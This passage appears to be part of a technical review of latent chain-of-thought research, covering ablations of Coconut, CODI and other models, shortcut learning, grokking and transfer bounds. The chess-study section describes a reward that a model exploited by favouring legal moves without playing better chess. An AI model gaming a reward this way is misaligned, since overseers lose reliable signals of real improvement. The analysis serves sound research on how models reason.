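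On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the latent models rarely needed any of their latent thoughts to reach their final answer, while models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps. On GSM8K-Aug, the latent models needed some of their thoughts, but a smaller share than the models that wrote out their steps.

Coconut does not need its latent thoughts to solve ProsQA, which undercuts the claim that it solves the task by searching several branches in those thoughts. Hao and colleagues saw probability concentrate on one category after the second thought and interpreted this as a narrowing search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the leading category was already the model's final answer. The model might still search while it reads the question, or use the thoughts when they are available.

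Models trained from scratch may behave differently. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found a parallel search on ProsQA in models that learned latent reasoning from scratch, but not in models that started from a pretrained language model. It is unclear whether this holds beyond very small, two-layer networks.

To find out where the gains come from, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, with latent thoughts, or with written steps. All three modes shared the same weights and training data. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the latent mode was than the direct one:

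| Model | GSM8K-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | −2.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Trained separately, CODI on Llama scored 56.0% on GSM8K-Aug, while a model trained only on questions and answers scored 30.1%. When both methods shared one model, CODI's advantage over direct answering disappeared. Much of the usual gain therefore seems to come from the training data.

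The GSM8K-Aug results are compatible with the early-stopping test. The shared models were trained to answer directly, while an ordinary Coconut model is never trained to answer without written steps or latent thoughts. A model can depend on its latent thoughts because of how it was trained, even if another model could learn to do the task without them. Sharing the weights among three modes may also have weakened the latent mode.

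### Numbers that follow the question

Decoding latent thoughts gives more favourable results on arithmetic. In one GSM8K-Aug problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe multiplied a Coconut model's latent thoughts by W, they found the two partial results, 30 and 40, followed by the answer, 70.

They wrote a program to search for complete solutions of this kind among the ten highest-scoring tokens of each thought, allowing numbers from the question as inputs. It found a correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models got right, and in 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. Solutions from unrelated problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, even when the program took the best of five, so searching many tokens does not by itself explain the matches.

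They also tested whether the decoded numbers change when the numbers in the question change. For the runner, this would mean changing 60 metres to 80 and checking whether the 180 in the first thought becomes 240. They made three such changes for each step and looked for a chain of steps leading to the answer. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could verify a full chain for 93% of correct answers if at least one of the three checks had to succeed, and for 67% if all three had to. The test used 460 problems whose numbers were easy to tell apart.

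The numbers in the thoughts therefore depend on the question. For the model to be using those numbers, its answer must also depend on them, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim to have shown. They cite an earlier experiment by Cywiński and colleagues that tested this on CODI by copying hidden states from one run into another. In three-step problems, the third and fifth thoughts held the results of the first two steps, and the model needed those results to answer well. This is the best evidence here that latent thoughts can carry out arithmetic steps.

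### One thought at a time

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, measured how much each latent thought matters on its own. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen3-4B, set one of the six latent thoughts to zero, and let the model finish. The *flip rate* is the share of questions whose answer changed.

The flip rate reached 10% to 20% or more for several models on GSM8K but mostly stayed below 10% on CommonsenseQA. It often peaked at a thought in the middle, and was usually higher for Coconut than for CODI and lower for stronger base models. This uneven pattern suggests that the thoughts have different roles, since the flip rate might be expected to vary less across positions if the models were only reacting to the zeros themselves. But a zero could also be more disruptive at some positions than at others.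 The flip rate counts any changed answer, whether or not a missing arithmetic step would produce that change.

The researchers then zeroed individual thoughts and measured how this changed the probability of the correct answer read out at later thoughts. Written reasoning behaved almost like a chain, with each step mainly affecting the next. The effects of latent thoughts often skipped steps, and in Coconut early thoughts frequently had their strongest effect directly on the last one. A model that solves the runner's problem by calculating 180 and then 540 would not need such a connection, but the connection does not rule out sequential reasoning, because attention lets a later thought draw directly on any earlier one.

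They also stopped the model early to see how soon a correct answer appeared. On CommonsenseQA, the share of solved questions rose quickly and levelled off after a few thoughts, while on GSM8K it often kept rising until the sixth. This measure counts a question as solved if the model gave the right answer at any stopping point so far, even if it later switched to a wrong one. Six independent random guesses among CommonsenseQA's five options would include the right one about 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). A model's successive answers are far from independent, so chance inflates the measure less than this, but the curves still overstate how early the model settles on an answer.

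### Stronger supervision and several options at once

Targets for each latent thought can prevent collapse, so they might also make a model use its thoughts. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared two methods they class as weakly supervised, Coconut and CODI, with two they class as strongly supervised, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. CoLaR trains each latent thought to match the average vector of several consecutive tokens (five in this study) from a written solution. They tested the methods with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K-Aug and ProsQA.

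With no latent thoughts, CODI on Llama still solved about 30% of the arithmetic problems. On ProsQA, every method except CoLaR kept almost all of its accuracy. CoLaR fell to nearly zero on arithmetic and to about 50% on ProsQA, the same as guessing between two options.

CODI's 30% accuracy on arithmetic without latent thoughts may just reflect the model's ability to answer directly, which is a simpler explanation than the shortcuts Cui and colleagues infer from such accuracy. It matches what Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured for Llama trained on answers alone. CODI scored 56.0% with latent thoughts in their study, so the other 26 points or so seem to depend on those thoughts.

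CoLaR's accuracy also fell without its thoughts, either because they do the reasoning or because the model was never trained to answer without them. The lack of training must explain part of the fall, because an ordinary model trained to answer directly scores well above zero on arithmetic and above chance on ProsQA. The study's case for strong supervision also depends mainly on CoLaR, since SIM-CoT behaved like the weakly supervised methods on ProsQA.

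In another test, the researchers added noise to a latent vector just before the answer. Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic with Llama fell from about 34% to 20%, while adding noise to a written chain in the same way reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The noise had more than a hundred times the norm of a typical thought (100 × √768 ≈ 2,770 for GPT-2, against 24), so no content could have survived in that vector. Earlier thoughts could still have informed the answer if they were left intact. In the written chain, noise right next to the answer may have disrupted the output itself, making the written steps look more important than they were.

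Cui and colleagues find that a single latent thought can encode several candidate steps, but the model drops some of them before exploring them properly and does not reliably end up favouring the right one. Stronger supervision also reduces the variety of options the thoughts retain. If this holds more widely, the supervision targets that make latent thoughts necessary also remove the parallel search that was supposed to be their advantage.

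Li, Bai and colleagues tested the same idea on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. They selected questions on which repeated sampling gave both answers, and scored each thought by the probability of the less likely answer, which can be at most 0.5. When they read the probabilities in the model's usual answer format, one answer dominated from early on. When they used a separate prompt designed to read out the hidden state, both answers kept substantial support until the last thought. This shows that information about both answers can persist, but an unsure model would produce the same result as one following two lines of reasoning.

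### Latent pictures

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* that models that reason about images use their latent thoughts even less. They examined Monet, LVR and Mirage, whose latent thoughts are supposed to represent intermediate pictures. The thoughts at a given position were very similar across different images and tasks, and successive thoughts became nearly identical, which is another case of latent collapse.

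The researchers then replaced all of Monet's latent thoughts with one fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5% on one visual benchmark and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. Mirage was similarly unaffected by random vectors with the usual mean and spread, except in one version whose latent values were close to zero. In that version, accuracy dropped sharply and the model began to repeat itself. Taken alone, this result could have suggested that the latent thoughts were essential.

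Li, Chen and colleagues also asked Monet 30 new questions about the same image regions. It answered 76.67% correctly when given the image, but when given only the latent thoughts it did worse than a model that guessed from the question's text. They then rewrote Monet's training data so that the model described the intermediate pictures in words, and this version beat Monet by 4.0% and 4.9% on two of the benchmarks.

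LanteRn solved most of its puzzles when researchers supplied the correct latent thoughts, which suggests that image models can use them. In Monet and Mirage, the thoughts may be useless because they are nearly the same for every image.

### The chess study

All these experiments examine models at one point in their training. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, applied the same tests before and after reinforcement learning to see whether this training made a chess model rely more on its latent thoughts. The model, Qwen3-14B, first learned from 12,002 positions, each with a good move and a written explanation in five sections: king safety, checks, captures, threats and improvement.

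A curriculum then replaced the sections one at a time with two latent thoughts each. The share of legal moves was 46% with one section replaced and 48% with two, but fell to 19% with three, which triggered a stopping rule. Reinforcement learning therefore started from the version with four latent thoughts, which still wrote three of its five sections in words before choosing a move.

Kshirsagar's first reward, in an earlier run with fully written reasoning, added points for a legal move to points for a good one. The model learned to collect the easier points for legality, and its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning. The replacement made legality a condition for earning anything else:

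- −1 for an illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false claim of checkmate
- 1 for correctly recognising checkmate
- exp(−loss/120) for any other legal move

The loss is how much worse, in hundredths of a pawn, the move is than the best one the chess program Stockfish found. A loss of 50 earns a reward of 0.66, a loss of 200 earns 0.19 and a loss of 500 earns 0.02.

This reward no longer adds a separate bonus for legality but still strongly favours legal moves. Suppose four attempts consist of two illegal moves, a terrible legal one with a loss of 500 and a decent one with a loss of 50. Their rewards are −1, −1, 0.02 and 0.66, and their GRPO advantages are −0.95, −0.95, 0.49 and 1.40. The terrible move has a positive advantage because it is legal, so training makes it more likely. As long as many attempts are illegal, the model can improve its reward considerably without playing better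 chess.

That is roughly what happened:

| Model | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's top move (%) | False checkmates per 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, supervised | 38 | 9 | 28 |
| Written steps, then GRPO | 52 | 10 | 0 |
| Latent thoughts, supervised | 48 | 10 | 19 |
| Latent thoughts, then GRPO | 61 | 9 | 0 |

The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% over 150 training steps, while the quality of the moves stayed about the same. On 42 positions where the latent model played a legal move both before and after reinforcement learning, the median difference in quality was zero. None of the test positions was a real checkmate, so a model that never announced checkmate would score perfectly in the last column.

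Reinforcement learning added 14 points of legality with written steps and 13 with latent thoughts, so the latent model's final nine-point lead arose almost entirely during the curriculum, which also gave it more supervised training. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Retesting the same trained model on the same 100 positions gave 58%, and testing it on 1,000 positions gave 56.7%. Kshirsagar did not test the earlier model on the larger set.

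### Six conditions, before and after

The causal tests compare the model's real thoughts with five replacements. The table shows the percentage of legal moves:

| Content of the four latent positions | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One fixed vector, the average of real thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
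| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

Random vectors did about as well as the real thoughts both before and after reinforcement learning, so training had not made the model rely on their content. Removing the thoughts lowered the score on the larger test by a small but statistically significant two points.

The thoughts had little usable content. Thoughts from different chess positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, both before and after reinforcement learning. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by √(2 × 0.008) ≈ 13% of their length, which could hold some information about the board. But replacing the thoughts with random vectors would have destroyed that information, and it hardly changed the legality of the moves.

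Zeroing removed most legal moves, but the figures suggest that it mainly broke the format of the answer, not the choice of move. On the larger test, only 19% of the outputs after zeroing contained a readable move, and about 59% of those (11.3/19) were legal, roughly the same as normal. Similarly, with padding tokens, 83.3% of the outputs were readable and 55% of those were legal. However, the positions that still produced readable output may have been easier ones.

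This also affects Kshirsagar's main conclusion, that reinforcement learning made the model more robust. After zeroing, the trained model kept 9 of its 58 legal moves (16%), while the earlier model kept 1 of 48 (2%). The difference is statistically significant, but the two models lost similar numbers of legal moves (49 and 47, respectively). Since the reward also penalised unreadable answers, the extra robustness may largely be a more stable output format.

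Kshirsagar also let reinforcement learning change the thoughts directly by replacing them with randomly sampled tokens, using Gumbel noise as in SofT-GRPO. Legality rose only from 44% to 50%. The method's gradient estimate has a known bias, so this run cannot show whether better thoughts would have helped.

The study has a single author and covers one model, one task and one training run per version. Its main limitation is that most of the explanation remained in words, so the written sections could make up for missing latent thoughts. Legality collapsed when the curriculum removed the text of a third section. The results are good evidence that this model ignored its four latent thoughts, but weaker evidence about a model that has to do all its reasoning in latent thoughts.

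A mathematics model called Switch, based on Qwen3-8B, gave somewhat different results. Kshirsagar reports that replacing its latent vectors with random ones lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19.0 points, and zeroing the vectors lowered it from 100% to 33.3%. These figures cover only problems that Switch had solved using the latent step, so any disturbance could only lower the score. Even so, the 9.5-point loss suggests that Switch's latent vectors may hold more useful content than the chess model's.

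### If training helps but the thoughts do not

Kshirsagar's explanation is that training with latent thoughts improves the weights, which then produce better answers whatever fills the latent positions. The results on ProsQA fit this well. Coconut on GPT-2 scored 98.0%, against 76.0% for a model trained on answers alone, even though it rarely needed any latent thoughts to reach its final answer.

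It is harder to attribute the benefit of the training to the latent thoughts themselves. Coconut training also includes written solutions, which the answers-only model does not get, and in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments it ran for 50 epochs on GPT-2 instead of 25. Deleting written steps can also work without putting vectors in their place, as it did for Deng, Choi and Shieber's multiplication model. A fair test would give two models the same written solutions and curriculum, with real latent thoughts in one and empty placeholders in the other. The chess study lacks such a comparison, so the ten-point gain in legality before reinforcement learning could come from the extra training alone.

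A change in the weights also doesn't explain how the model reaches its answers, because all training changes weights, including training that teaches a model to use its thoughts. In the chess model, 86% of the change from reinforcement learning (measured by squared changes in the weights) was in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Kshirsagar proposes transferring parts of this change to the earlier model to see what they do, but has not yet done so.

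A model with unused latent thoughts can still have an internalised reasoning policy if it performs the steps elsewhere in the network, as the multiplication model must. But a shortcut could also produce good answers without latent thoughts, so such answers do not prove that the model performs any steps. "Internalised" should therefore describe what a model has been shown to compute, not the presence of vectors between its question and its answer.

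If the hidden thoughts don't contribute to the answer, a latent reward model that scores them isn't evaluating the model's reasoning, and removing them would save time with almost no loss of accuracy. The model also loses the extra depth they were meant to provide, so it has to do all the calculation that precedes the first word of the answer in a single pass, however many thoughts it produces.

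## Transfer to longer problems

Six latent thoughts may be enough for the runner's two-step problem and too few for a problem with eight steps. *Transferability* is how much of a trained gain remains on problems unlike those of training. One way to measure it is

transfer = gain in accuracy on the new problems / gain in accuracy on problems like those of training

If training raises accuracy from 20% to 60% on two-step problems and from 10% to 30% on eight-step problems, half of the gain has transferred. (The ratio is misleading when the model already solved nearly all of one set, because it then had little room to improve.)

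The new problems may be the same kind as before, such as one where the runner sprints 80 metres instead of 60. They may be longer, such as one that asks for a whole team's total over a season. Or they may belong to another task, such as chess. Success in one case does not guarantee success in the others. For example, GPT-2 Small's 99% accuracy on new nine-digit multiplications does not show how well it would multiply ten-digit numbers.

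### Longer problems and extra computation

An experimenter can vary the number of operations a problem requires separately from the number of hidden steps the model runs. Running a six-thought model for 64 thoughts on the runner's problem tests whether it tolerates extra computation, and it may fail by overthinking. To test whether the model can do more in each thought, the experimenter can give it an eight-step problem and still allow only six thoughts. If it fails this second test, the step it learned may still be sound, and it may only have run out of thoughts.

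Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, varied both. They trained small looped models from scratch to follow chains of invented facts, just as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" leads first to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. With the same number of passes as in training, the models struggled with chains that had more links, or hops, than those they had learned. Extra passes helped only the models trained with more than four. Among models that had all learned chains of up to 12 hops, one trained with six passes reached 14 hops and one trained with eight reached 19. The learned step therefore still worked well beyond 12 hops, and the models had struggled because they had too few passes. Beyond a certain point, more passes made the models less certain of the right answer, and this overthinking limited the length of chain they could follow.

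### The expected fall

Suppose a model does each step correctly 98% of the time and never repairs an error. If the errors are independent, its accuracy over T steps is

0.98ᵀ

which is about 89% for six steps and 78% for 12. A fall of this size does not mean that the skill failed to transfer, because each step works as well as before. A steeper fall suggests that the step itself has become less reliable or that a shortcut has stopped working. If accuracy drops from 89% at six steps to 40% at 12, each of the additional steps succeeded only about 88% of the time, since (0.40/0.89)^(1/6) ≈ 0.88.

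The baseline also depends on the answer format. If a model has a 78% chance of completing 12 steps without an error, and guesses between two options whenever it has made one, its expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.78 ≈ 89%. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide much of the effect of these errors.

### An arithmetic shortcut

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, showed how a shortcut can arise and fail. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of one to five additions and subtractions, such as

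a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b

and the model had to give c without writing a or b. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so results wrap around after 22 and every number fits in one token.

When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model scored 100% on new problems of up to five steps, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. The model did work step by step. Accuracy collapsed when Lin and colleagues let each token attend only to its own equation, but recovered quickly once tokens could also attend to the previous one. The drop at seven steps is still steeper than the baseline, which predicts 98.8%. One possible reason is that seven steps are hard to fit into 12 layers.

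The result was very different when they shuffled the equations in the training data. The table shows this second model's accuracy in per cent, with the test equations in order, by how many equations subtract a variable (as in 3 − a):

| Steps | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

On five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables, the model did no better than random guessing among 23 numbers, which would be right about 4% of the time.

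Lin and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to add and subtract the numbers directly, without working out the variables. In the example, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the right answer, 9. But if the middle equation is b = 3 − a, then b is −5 and c is −1, or 22 modulo 23. Subtracting a means subtracting both 6 and 2, although neither has a minus sign in front of it. Taking each number with its own sign would give 15.

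Shuffling encourages this shortcut because it makes honest calculation harder. The model must first find the equation that defines each variable, whereas a sum of signed numbers comes out the same in any order. The training data also rewarded the shortcut often. Each equation after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so the shortcut gives the right answer on at least 0.75^(T − 1) of the problems with T steps:

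| Steps | Problems without a subtracted variable (%) | Model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 87 |
| 4 | 42 | 57 |
| 5 | 32 | 43 |
| 6 | 24 | 23 |

At the problem lengths used in training, the model could also handle some subtracted variables. At six steps, one more than in training, its accuracy was no higher than the shortcut alone would give. This close match may be partly luck, because the model missed some five-step problems even when no variable was subtracted.

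This case also shows that the step-accuracy baseline cannot distinguish a shortcut that always fails on a quarter of the steps from a genuine computation of the step that fails at random a quarter of the time, because both produce the same curve. Lin and colleagues sorted the problems by the feature that makes the shortcut fail, which can separate the two.

The same pattern appeared in large models from 2024 that had to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so length was not its main difficulty.

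Lin and colleagues also describe the first model's method as a shortcut, because it never had to look up where a variable came from. This is too broad a use of the term, since the model calculated and reused intermediate results, and its accuracy on seven-step problems barely changed with the number of subtracted variables. However, it had not learned to put the equations in order.

### Facts that were never combined

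Before 2024, researchers had repeatedly found that language models could know two facts and still fail to combine them without writing out their reasoning. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small transformer could learn to combine facts this way, but very slowly. The eight-layer model learned 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop combinations of them. It fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to then it had got at most 9.2% of unseen combinations right. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call such late generalisation *grokking*.

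Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how much the model has to store. Memorising everything takes 313,600 entries. A model that combines facts stores each single fact at most twice, once in the lower layers for the first hop and once in the upper layers for the second, for a total of at most 80,000 entries. Training reaches the memorised solution first, then gradually moves to the smaller one because weight decay favours solutions that store less.

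The two copies also explain a failure of transfer. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 5% of the facts only singly, never in combination. Even after two million steps, the model could not combine these facts with one another, because training had never required a copy of them in the upper layers. The model did transfer to such facts when the task was to compare two people's ages, because it could look up both ages in the same lower layers and so needed only one copy.

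A looped model uses the same layers for both hops, so one copy of each fact should also be enough. Kohli and colleagues confirmed this with a four-layer block. The model never learned to combine the set-aside facts when the block ran once. It learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data when the block ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer model, which uses as much computation as running the block twice, failed to learn this.

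*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer, without looping, can also combine facts it never saw combined in training if the single facts are presented differently. Those facts had to be shown in a form suited to the second hop, and the facts that did appear in combinations had to share that form so that the rule learned from them carried over. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) adds that with enough single and combined facts, a model can reach the same transfer without the long delay, and that a grokked model does not always combine facts in the general way. The data therefore matter at least as much as the length of training.

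### Five versions of one model

In these experiments, hidden reasoning transferred when the model could reuse one operation. *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports the strongest case so far, in which latent thoughts transferred to longer problems better than written steps did.

Their puzzles extend ProsQA, the set on which Coconut had beaten written reasoning. Each puzzle lists statements of the form "A is B" in random order. Together they form a network of one-way links, and the model has to decide which of two candidates can be reached from a given starting point. The size of a puzzle is the number of links on the shortest path. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of the same four-layer network on 400,000 puzzles of size 3 to 6, all from random weights, and tested them on sizes 7 to 12:

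| Version | Between question and answer | Sizes 3 to 6 | Sizes 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Weakest, varies with the seed | Well below the latent versions |
| Pause | Six identical placeholder vectors | Close to the latent versions | Well below the latent versions |
| Written | The shortest path, statement by statement | High, but falls with size | Worst |
| Full latent | Six latent thoughts; the answer can also draw on the question | Nearly perfect | Second best |
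| Bottleneck latent | Six latent thoughts; the answer can draw only on them | Nearly perfect | Best, by a small margin |

The latent versions learned from the answers alone, without written steps, a curriculum or reinforcement learning.

Part of the explanation is that the other versions used shortcuts. In the training puzzles, the right candidate tended to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang redirected one or two links to reverse this, without changing the right answer, the direct and pause versions lost much of their accuracy. The change hardly affected the written version, but that version relied on a similar cue at the start of the path, where it tended to choose a next point with few incoming and many outgoing links. Neither change had much effect on the latent versions.

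The format of the written proofs probably made the model more likely to rely on the cue at the start. The proofs contained only the correct path, so the model had to search within its layers for the branch that led to a candidate before writing the first statement. If it chose the wrong branch, it was then committed to it. The written version also had to produce proofs of 7 to 12 statements after learning from proofs of 3 to 6, while the latent versions used six thoughts throughout. Cheng and Zhang did not test a written search that lists every branch, which would be a fairer comparison.

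### The search algorithm

Cheng and Zhang conclude that the bottleneck version learned to search forward along all branches at once. In its strict form, the algorithm starts with the set F₀ = {r}, where r is the starting point, and repeats one operation:

Fₙ₊₁ = all points that a link from some point in Fₙ leads to

If r leads to a and b, a leads to c, and b leads to d, the sets are {r}, {a, b} and {c, d}. The search only has to check which candidate appears, without ever choosing between a and b.

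In the network, each latent thought holds roughly the set of points reached so far. An attention head in the last layer matches these points with the left-hand sides of the statements and retrieves the matching right-hand sides. The feed-forward part of that layer helps add the result to the next thought. Several heads compare the thought with the two candidates.

The causal evidence is fairly strong. Cheng and Zhang swapped two links at a chosen depth so that the other candidate became the right answer, then transplanted a single latent thought from the altered puzzle into the original. An early thought was enough to change the answer when the swapped links were near the start, but only later thoughts changed it when the links were deeper, as expected from a forward search. They also replaced the outputs of 12 of the network's 20 attention heads and feed-forward blocks with averages while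 it computed its thoughts. With only the other eight intact, the network gave the same answer as the full network on 90.9% of the longer puzzles, compared with 55.8% when the eight were chosen at random.

The algorithm follows the formula only loosely. The model solved puzzles of size 12 with six thoughts, so each thought must cover two links on average, unless the network does part of the search while it processes the question. Accuracy also held up with five or seven thoughts.

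Cheng and Zhang generated the longer puzzles with a different program, so length was not the only change. This program builds two separate chains of equal length and gives both candidates exactly one incoming link, which removes the cue that the direct and pause versions relied on. Those versions would probably have done worse on short puzzles from the same program too, and testing them on such puzzles would show how much of the fall in performance comes from length. The latent versions' result stands either way, because they succeeded despite both changes.

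### Why it worked there

The task needs only one operation, which the network can repeat without knowing how long the path is. The network also has little to store between steps. The longer puzzles have 28 points, so 28 yes-or-no values are enough to record which points have been reached, and a latent thought has 256 numbers to hold them. A word problem may require a different operation at every step, as well as exact numbers, which latent thoughts seem to store poorly.

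The networks also started from random weights, so they could not rely on anything learned in pretraining. That may explain why they differed from Dilgren and Wiegreffe's pretrained Coconut models, which rarely needed their latent thoughts on the original ProsQA.

Finally, the bottleneck, which ordinary continuous-thought models lack, forced the model to answer only through its thoughts. Without the bottleneck, the full latent version still transferred well, but the transplant pattern was less clear and accuracy fell when one thought was missing.

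Cheng and Zhang's experiment refutes the general claim that hidden reasoning cannot transfer to longer problems. They say it is unknown whether the result holds for larger pretrained models and more natural problems.

### A bound for written chains

Written chains have a theoretical guarantee that latent thoughts lack. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that the expected loss on a long problem is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on its steps:

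R_final ≤ (B · k / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

Here Rᵢ is the model's average loss on step i when all earlier steps are correct, k is the number of tokens in a step, and B is the largest possible loss on a single token. The constant does not depend on the number of steps, T.

The proof relies on the model always writing its most probable token. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most ½, so its loss was at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. The average loss over the step's k tokens was then at least 0.69/k, so the probability of an error in step i is at most k · Rᵢ / log 2. Until the first error, the text is identical to a correct solution, so each step starts from the right place. The probability of any error is therefore at most the sum of these probabilities over all steps. With ten tokens per step and an average loss of 0.001 on each of 12 steps, it is at most 10 × 0.012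 / 0.69 ≈ 17%.

This bound is close to the step-accuracy baseline but does not require independent errors. If each of 12 steps fails 2% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 24%, compared with 22% if the errors are independent. Liang and colleagues also construct a task where the error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so this growth cannot be avoided in general.

The training data must also contain steps like those of the long problem. If they differ, the bound gains an extra term for every step. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to apply operations such as reversing or duplicating to sequences of symbols. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

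| Length of training problems | Form of the solution | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 1 | Answer only | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Written steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 | Answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 | Written steps | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 and 5 | Answer only | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

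The model that wrote out its steps transferred far better than the answer-only models, but its accuracy still fell faster than the baseline predicts. It scored 99.3% at three steps, from which the baseline predicts 98% at nine, but it scored only 79.3% there. The later steps may have been harder, because each duplication doubles the sequence and longer problems can contain more duplications. The answer-only models had no latent thoughts, so their poor results do not show how a continuous-thought model would perform.

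The written steps must also contain everything the next step needs. In a related set of experiments, when Liang and colleagues removed each step's input and the list of remaining operations from the text, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

### The same bound for latent thoughts

Some of the theorem's conditions could hold for latent thoughts. Coconut uses the same network for every thought, and the thoughts can attend to the question, so the necessary information can remain available.

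The condition that each step starts from exactly the right place does not carry over. Writing a token removes small errors, since a probability of 0.7 or 0.9 for "180" produces the same word. A latent thought passes them on. If each step adds an error of size δ and, like a pass through a loop, multiplies the error it receives by a growth factor a, the total after T steps is

δ · (1 + a + a² + … + a^(T − 1))

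With a = 1.2, the error is 9.9δ after six steps and 39.6δ after 12, so doubling the length quadruples it. With a = 0.8, it rises only from 3.7δ to 4.7δ. A similar bound for latent thoughts would therefore need an assumption about a, which the proof for written chains does not require.

There is also no obvious loss to add up across thoughts. Coconut has no loss for individual thoughts. SIM-CoT has one for each thought, but a thought can contain "3 × 60 = 180" without the model using it, so the losses could add up to a small total even when the answer is wrong.

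An experimenter could use the bottleneck model to test a weaker version of the bound. They would read the set of reached points from each thought, measure how often a correct set leads to an incorrect one, and compare the sum of these error rates with the final error on puzzles of size 7 to 12. A final error well above the sum would mean that small errors were building up inside thoughts that still looked correct. Even a good match would not settle whether the bound holds under reinforcement learning, because Liang and colleagues' theorem covers only supervised training on visible steps.

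## Transfer to other kinds of task

A model whose hidden search works on longer puzzles may be no better at arithmetic, because arithmetic needs exact intermediate results. A search puzzle needs only a yes or no for each point, so the network can still treat 0.8 as a yes, and a few wrong branches do little harm as long as the right one is among them. In the runner's problem, a first result of 179 instead of 180 leads to 537 instead of 540.

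Training on one kind of task can teach habits that are useless or harmful on another. Transferability can be negative if training damages an ability the model already had.

### Keeping options open or committing to one

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, which appeared in February 2026, develops this contrast into a theory. It starts from the accuracy that Hao and colleagues measured with GPT-2 on arithmetic (GSM8K) and two sets of logic puzzles, in per cent:

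| Training | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

The theory explains the pattern by how strongly a model commits to one next step. Its measure is the *Symbolic Index*, the probability of the most likely next token:

I = max p(token)

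A high index protects arithmetic. If the top token has probability I, the runner-up has at most 1 − I, so the gap between their raw scores is at least log(I / (1 − I)). That is 4.6 for an index of 0.99 and 0.4 for an index of 0.6. Picking a token removes any disturbance too small to close the gap, whereas latent thoughts pass it on. The paper's limit on the accumulated error has the same form as the sum given for longer problems, except that it squares the growth factor because it measures squared error. (The theorem gives this as an exact value, but its proof establishes only an upper limit.)

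A high index harms search. With B valid next steps, an unbiased searcher would give each a probability of 1/B. The theory measures how far a model is from this ideal by

D = Σᵢ (1/B) · log((1/B) / pᵢ)

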